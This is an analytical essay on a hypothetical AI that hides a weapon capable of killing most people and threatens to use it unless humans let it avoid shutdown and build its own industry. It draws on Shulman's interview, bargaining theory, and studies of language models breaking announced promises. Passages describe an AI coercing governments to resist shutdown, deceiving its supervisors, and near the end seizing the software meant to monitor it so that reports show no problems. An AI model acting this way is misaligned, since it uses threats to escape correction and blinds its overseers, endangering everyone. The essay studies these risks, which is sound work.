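Suppose training fails in this way, and an AI with aims its developers never intended gains control of a weapon that could kill most people. It keeps the weapon hidden and threatens to use it if anyone tries to shut the AI down or stop it from building its own power stations, factories and robots. It promises to treat people well if they leave it alone.

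Carl Shulman described a threat of this kind in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said governments could destroy the data centres running a misbehaving AI, but might hesitate if it had shown that it could kill the overwhelming majority of their citizens. Patel asked whether governments wouldn't realise that losing most of their population is better than losing all power to the AI, since the threat is obviously a step towards a takeover.

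Shulman answered that officials would be choosing between certain death now and a future they couldn't predict. If they gave in, they might catch up with the AI, or it might keep its promises. He called the threat a "starting bargaining position" that wouldn't be enough to take over everything but could hold off many countermeasures.

### Dying now or trusting a promise

Anyone applying the compliance rule here has to assign separate values to the attack and a later betrayal. The attack might kill most people but leave the survivors in charge of what remained. If people comply and the AI then breaks its promise, they may permanently lose everything.

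Suppose the attack would cost people 80 and a later betrayal 100. The AI would carry out its threat nine times in ten, so refusing costs 72 on average. Complying costs 10 even if the AI keeps its word, because people have to live beside an armed power they can't control. They should then comply if they put the chance of betrayal below 62 percent. Two other ways of valuing the outcomes give very different limits:

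| Who is deciding | Cost of the attack | Cost of betrayal | Highest chance of betrayal worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks the survivors could rebuild | 80 | 100 | 62% |
| Someone who expects to die in the attack | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| Someone who also counts future generations | 80 | 500 | 12% |

Patel treats betrayal as close to certain because he thinks the whole purpose of the demand is a takeover. If he is right, people should refuse in all three cases. Shulman leaves the chance of betrayal open. He describes refusal as certain death, which puts officials in the second row, where they can comply even if they strongly suspect a trick. So the two disagree about how likely the AI is to break its word and about how much worse a takeover would be than the attack.

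Shulman suggests that people might use the delay to catch up. If officials think betrayal is 80 percent likely but see a one-in-four chance of finding the weapon or building defences first, the effective risk falls to 60 percent, which is just low enough for the first row. But the AI is also asking for time, and it may make better use of it than people do.

### A demand that grows while people obey it

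When a hidden AI threatens mass death if people interfere, doing nothing is a concession, even though the demand sounds like deterrence. Each day without an attack seems to confirm the AI's promise, as it does for someone who stays behind a guard's line. Unlike that line, however, the AI's demand grows over time. Compliance means tolerating one factory in the first month but may mean tolerating a thousand by the twelfth, and people may be unable to take back what they have conceded.

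The concession also shifts power more sharply than in most of the historical cases. An AI that depends on human power stations and spare parts has something to lose in a war. Having its own industry would improve its odds of winning and reduce what it would lose.

The second change matters as much as the first. In the example of two parties dividing $100, suppose a war today would destroy half the money and give each side an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting now is then worth $25 to humanity. Suppose also that the AI would win 95 percent of the time once it has its own industry. If a later war would still destroy half the money, the AI could insist on $47.50. That leaves people up to $52.50, so they may be wise to let it build. If the later war would destroy only 5 percent, the AI could insist on about $90. People would then keep less than $10 and would do better, on average, to fight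 now. Anyone who dreads extinction might still prefer a safe $10 to a gamble, but the AI cannot guarantee that they would keep it.

Shulman gave Patel a reason to expect that the AI would lose little it valued in the later war. Developers constantly create and delete copies of an AI during training, so the goals it ends up with may not include keeping any particular copy alive. Such an AI could accept a war that destroyed almost everything, as long as a few copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild. Shulman added that rebuilding this way would take much better technology than people have now, because modern industry depends on enormous supply chains. The AI is demanding time to overcome that dependence.

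### Why AIs and people might fail to strike a bargain

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to conflicts of this sort. He considers AIs that have their own goals and roughly human levels of power. He excludes vastly stronger AIs because a bargaining model explains little about such one-sided conflicts.

Goldstein expects AIs to keep gaining power relative to people. AI performance has improved predictably with more data and computing, sometimes with sudden jumps on particular tasks, and AIs may increasingly help to improve one another. As in other power shifts, this gives people a reason to attack early, and the AI, foreseeing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

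Some bargains would themselves shift power. Accepting an off-switch would make an AI weaker, and being allowed to improve itself would make it stronger. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground and thinks no obvious compromise is possible, because even a limited right to self-improvement is a limited power shift. That seems too pessimistic, since in Fearon's model two states can avoid war by transferring power in small enough steps. But people may be unable to tell how large each step is, since Goldstein argues elsewhere in the paper that nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. That argument also weakens his own evidence for sudden jumps in power, which comes from test scores.

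A bargain also needs a recognisable stopping place. States at war have often stopped at a river or a coastline, or spared each other's civilians because both had civilians to lose. An AI may have no cities, civilians or borders, and so no natural point at which both sides would agree that it had built enough. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, along with limits on how fast their abilities grow. A border would make it easier to notice factories in the wrong place, but it wouldn't help anyone find the weapon.

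### What would hold the AI to its word

Several of the remedies for an unbelievable promise would work on an AI that still needed people, but its demand would put an end to most of those:

| Reason to keep the promise | While the AI needs human industry | Once it has its own |
|---|---|---|
| Later deals with people | It needs their electricity, parts and labour | It may need nothing from them |
| A stake in people's survival | People keep its computers running | Robots can do the work |
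| Human retaliation | People can destroy its data centres | It can rebuild |
| An outside enforcer | Possibly a rival AI | Possibly a rival AI |
| Giving up the weapon | It can't prove there isn't another | It can't prove there isn't another |

Exchange in stages fails for the same reason. The AI could build one factory at a time and admit inspectors after each, but both sides know that once the AI can manage without people, it has little reason to behave well.

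An AI can run as thousands of copies, so it is also unclear who would be making the promise. If the copies all have the same aims, they may be more reliable than a criminal gang, because either all of them will keep the promise or none will. But copies given different instructions or further training can develop different aims, and any copy that knows where the weapon is could make a new threat, so people would have to trust every copy.

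A harder problem is that an AI that builds its own industry will probably also improve itself, and the improved version may see no reason to keep the earlier version's promise. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another online supplement to their book, that few adults feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. The earlier version may sincerely intend to stop but be wrong about what it will become.

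A formal treaty would not help much either. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider whether an AI and a company could sign a contract not to harm each other, and explain that courts could never enforce it. If the AI broke the contract by overpowering humanity, there would be no working court left, and perhaps nobody left to bring a suit.

People have similar trouble reassuring the AI. Salib and Goldstein note that companies own their AIs and have good commercial reasons to delete or retrain one whose goals differ from theirs. A legal right not to be shut down would cost the owners money, so an AI would doubt that people would respect that right for long. The threat of punishment also can't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted. An AI that has just revealed that it has a weapon of mass murder has even less reason to believe a promise to leave it alone.

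### Telling promise-keepers from promise-breakers

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might be able to bind itself to a promise, but they object that people couldn't tell whether it had. They imagine a laboratory that knows a reckless rival will release a deadly superintelligence in two months. The laboratory's own AI offers to stop the rival and treat humanity well if the laboratory lets it grow. The AI would make this offer whether or not it would keep its word. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?* argues that because people treat "betrayers and dealkeepers alike", an AI gains nothing by being the kind that keeps its deals. The same would apply to a blackmailing AI, which would make the same threat and the same promise whether or not it was honest.

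Work on a way round this problem starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two criminals in separate cells each face two years in prison. Each can inform on the other, which takes a year off the informer's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Informing is better for each whatever the other does, so both inform and each serves three years.

In 2014, researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work published an analysis of the same dilemma for computer programs that can read each other's code. One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if programmers wrote them in different languages. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", then it can prove the statement. "Both FairBots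 cooperate" is such a statement, since a proof of it would make each of them cooperate, so both FairBots can find the proof they need.

FairBot cooperates with another program only if that program really will cooperate, so it doesn't have to rely on the program's word. Two superintelligences might be able to deal with each other in a similar way, but people can't read an AI well enough to take part, and they would also need to predict its successor. If the AI offers them tools for reading its mind, they have to trust the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI clever enough to design a robust safeguard could also leave a way past it.

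A target only needs the chance of betrayal to be low enough, though, not a proof. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell which cars work should still pay $8,000 if at least 80 percent of the cars on offer do. But they answer that a dealer who recognises an ignorant buyer will bring out the broken cars. Because people can't check whether an AI will keep its promises, the only AIs that will are those that value keeping them for its own sake.

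Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs that honour their deals will be very rare. In their account, human honour is a shortcut that evolved because our ancestors dealt with the same people repeatedly, and training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. Even human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as it did when settlers wanted land that treaties had left to Native Americans. The claim that such AIs will be rare is a forecast about what training produces, and the FairBot result isn't evidence for or against it. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals, but they expect this to break down in a superintelligence.

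### How well current models keep promises

Experiments on language models give some idea of how weaker AIs behave. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six games about sharing costs or resources. In one, players announce how many fish they will take from a lake that collapses if the total catch is too large. A model counted as breaking a promise if it publicly announced one move and then privately made another. The models broke their promises in 56.6 percent of cases, usually to their own advantage. Most of the time, their written reasoning showed no sign that they knew they were breaking a promise.

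This looks worse than it is, because the researchers chose the announcements and the models only chose whether to follow them. Each game also lasted a single round, with no penalty for breaking a promise. Under those conditions, a person might not feel very bound by a promise someone else had chosen for them either.

A second experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removed both of these limits. Three models played for ten rounds, and in each round they wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan contained the departure more than 90 percent of the time. Yet the same model could be always honest in one game and almost never honest in another. The models also differed in whether they treated announcements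 as binding or as empty talk, and the resulting gaps in their winnings appeared at once and lasted all ten rounds.

A model's good record in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, and nobody can test in advance whether a superintelligence would keep its word after a takeover. The private plans, however, gave the researchers a written record of the intention to cheat, which targets of a threat almost never have. Such a record is available only as long as models write their real plans where people can read them.

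Keeping a promise also requires knowing who may cancel it. The models in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) made commitments in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models, and those that reasoned at length before answering, dropped a promise when anybody told them to, not just the person they had made it to. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Giving the models an explicit rule about who could release them stopped them from dropping promises on the wrong person's word. The chats were scripted and the stakes trivial, but an AI's promise offers little assurance if any bystander can cancel it.

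None of these experiments involved a threat. The models also had no weapon, no known lasting aims and nothing real to gain, so the results are better evidence about AI used as office software than about AI that blackmails people.

### Choosing an honourable AI, or checking what it does

Some people hope to find or train an AI that would keep its word even if it lost an enormous amount by doing so. Its developers would offer it a fair exchange before letting it become powerful. They would let it grow and pursue its own projects, and in return it would do one limited thing for humanity, such as preventing anyone from building a more dangerous AI. Supporters argue that some people could be trusted with such a bargain, and that an AI would owe its existence to the people offering the bargain.

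Developers who require an AI to make such a promise could become more likely to choose a dishonourable one. Suppose that one candidate in ten is honourable, and that half of the honourable ones decline because they aren't sure they could keep the promise. The dishonourable ones all accept. Of every hundred candidates, 95 accept and only five of those are honourable, so requiring the promise roughly halves the developers' chance of choosing an honourable AI. The developers need evidence of honour besides the AI's willingness to make promises, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't get it.

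In the blackmail case, people have some evidence that the AI is untrustworthy. To have a secret weapon, it must have deceived the people who were supposed to supervise it, and it is threatening to kill billions of people. An honourable AI might conceivably do both if it thought its owners were about to destroy it, but few targets would start by assuming that.

A different approach is to check an AI's actions and ignore its motives. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an AI agent can act only through a gate called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must prove mathematically that the action obeys its contract. A small, simple program checks the proof, and if it finds a mistake, the Airlock blocks the action and tells the agent why. A travel assistant's contract might say that it can't spend more than 2,000, book a hotel rated below 7 or disclose documents to anyone except the consulate.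 Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is difficult, so people can leave the finding to an agent they don't trust.

This avoids the problem of unreadable motives, because a dishonest agent can't act on its dishonesty through the gate. It works only if the agent has no other way to act. An AI with a hidden weapon already has one, and a factory it controls would give it more. A computer must also be able to check the contract. "Spend no more than 2,000" is easy to state precisely, but nobody knows how to write "never threaten us again" as a condition on individual actions. Verified commitments are therefore a promising way to keep an AI from getting a weapon, but they do little to make its promises believable once it has one.

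### Trade between people and an AI that doesn't care about them

People don't have to trust an AI's character if it would lose by breaking its word. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can punish it, and they will if punishing it leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. The AI foresees this and buys the zinc.

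A hidden weapon breaks this arrangement. Suppose a theft does people 30 units of harm and punishing it does them 10. They will punish it, so the AI trades instead of stealing. If punishment would also provoke an attack that does 80 units of harm, they will put up with the theft, and the AI can steal.

Thompson then asks what would restrain an AI that people can't punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, their current AI has to take less or lose them. If there is no rival, a patient AI will tax people, like Olson's stationary bandit. Suppose it can seize 100 this year and only 10 a year afterwards, or take 40 every year. The tax is better for the AI if it values next year's income at least two-thirds as much as this year's. And if the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance for more. Thompson concludes that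 the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. He expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient.

But patience can also work against people. In every version of the model, people produce something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose instead that the AI could spend 200 on robots that would bring in 60 a year from next year, replacing the 40 it collects in tax. The investment is worthwhile if the AI values next year's income at more than about 91 percent of this year's, so a very patient AI would replace the people a fairly patient one would tax. Thompson argues that an AI might leave ordinary work to people even if it could do the work better, because it had more valuable uses for its time. That reasoning fails if the AI can build more machines cheaply, or if people use land and energy worth more to it than their work.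 His standard for avoiding catastrophe is also low, since he says the same model covers an AI that keeps people as slaves.

Salib and Goldstein want to make peace more profitable before relations reach that point, by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue. In their model, each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if both leave the other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack. Trade changes this because courts can enforce small exchanges and the two sides can repeat them. Exchanging some computing time for a new vaccine, for example, earns each side only 3, but after 1,667 such exchanges each has earned more than it could have by attacking.

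This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would only mean that more exchanges were necessary. But if an AI values each exchange at less than 99.94 percent of the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. That threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. With one exchange a day, the AI would only have to value next year at 80 percent of this year, and there could be millions of exchanges a day, which would lower the yearly requirement further. The more serious condition is that people continue to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein agree that the scheme does little good otherwise. They also point out that mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because each side will still attack if it expects the other to.

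The proposal would withhold three rights from AIs: to improve themselves, to reproduce and to keep their activities private. Each could upset the balance of power or hide a change in it. An AI that demands to build its own industry without interference is asking for all three. The proposal is therefore much better suited to preventing this kind of blackmail than to settling it. An AI that can earn what it wants has less reason to acquire a weapon. But an AI that already has a weapon and wants independence is asking people to give up the conditions that make trade safe.

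### Giving in without believing the promise

Such blackmail could still work. Officials in the second row of the first table should comply even if they think betrayal is 75 percent likely. The AI could put individual leaders in the same position. Shulman suggested to Patel that it might learn where they were and threaten to kill them that day. A leader who would sacrifice a great deal for the country's future may still find it hard to refuse with an hour to decide.

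The AI could also let people see it keeping part of its promise. In another of Shulman's scenarios, it harms only those who resist and protects those who surrender. Everyone else can then see that the people who surrendered are still alive. This is good evidence that the AI will keep its word while it still has people to persuade. Frightened people may not realize that it is poor evidence of what the AI will do once nobody is left to resist.

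Division among governments helps the AI. Because people comply by doing nothing, the AI doesn't need anyone's agreement. Those who want to resist have to organise, and they are complying for as long as they argue about it. The AI may need only one country to host its factories. If ten governments each have an independent 10 percent chance of accepting, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. The others then have less reason to hold out, since they could suffer the attack without preventing the takeover.

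Shulman thinks the AI could offer a lot to a government falling behind its rivals, including advanced technology whose benefits the government could check immediately. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robots, though he conceded that the AI might pretend to be a human organisation. History suggests that such alliances can end badly. Shulman pointed out that most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people allied with the Spanish, and that the Spanish gradually subjugated them too. The allies had real grievances against the Aztecs, and each group may have chosen sensibly given what it expected the others to do.

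If governments could convince an AI that they would never give in, it would have less reason to threaten them, but it would still have the weapon and the same aims. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of finishing its industry in secret, and governments would yield to an open threat 80 percent of the time. The AI does better by making the threat. If governments cut their chance of yielding to 30 percent, it does better by staying hidden. Their resolve has then reduced the AI's chance of success from 80 to 60 percent, which helps but still leaves it more likely to succeed than fail.

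An AI may do better to keep its intentions secret than to make a threat. In the scenario Shulman thought could leave people most helpless, AIs have already taken control of the software meant to monitor them. People go on building robots and automated armies because every report shows no problems, and they learn of the takeover when the machines stop obeying orders. AIs with that option would reveal themselves early only if they feared discovery or replacement by newer models. The threat is therefore most likely to come from an AI that people have just caught, when they have the most reason to shut it down and it has the least to lose.

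An AI that expected people to refuse could also attack without making any demand. Attacking while it still needs human workers would damage its own prospects, so people can probably refuse most safely during this early period. They may not know when it stops needing them. Shulman places the decisive loss before any threat, when people lose control of the software that trains and monitors AI systems, which they might not notice at the time.
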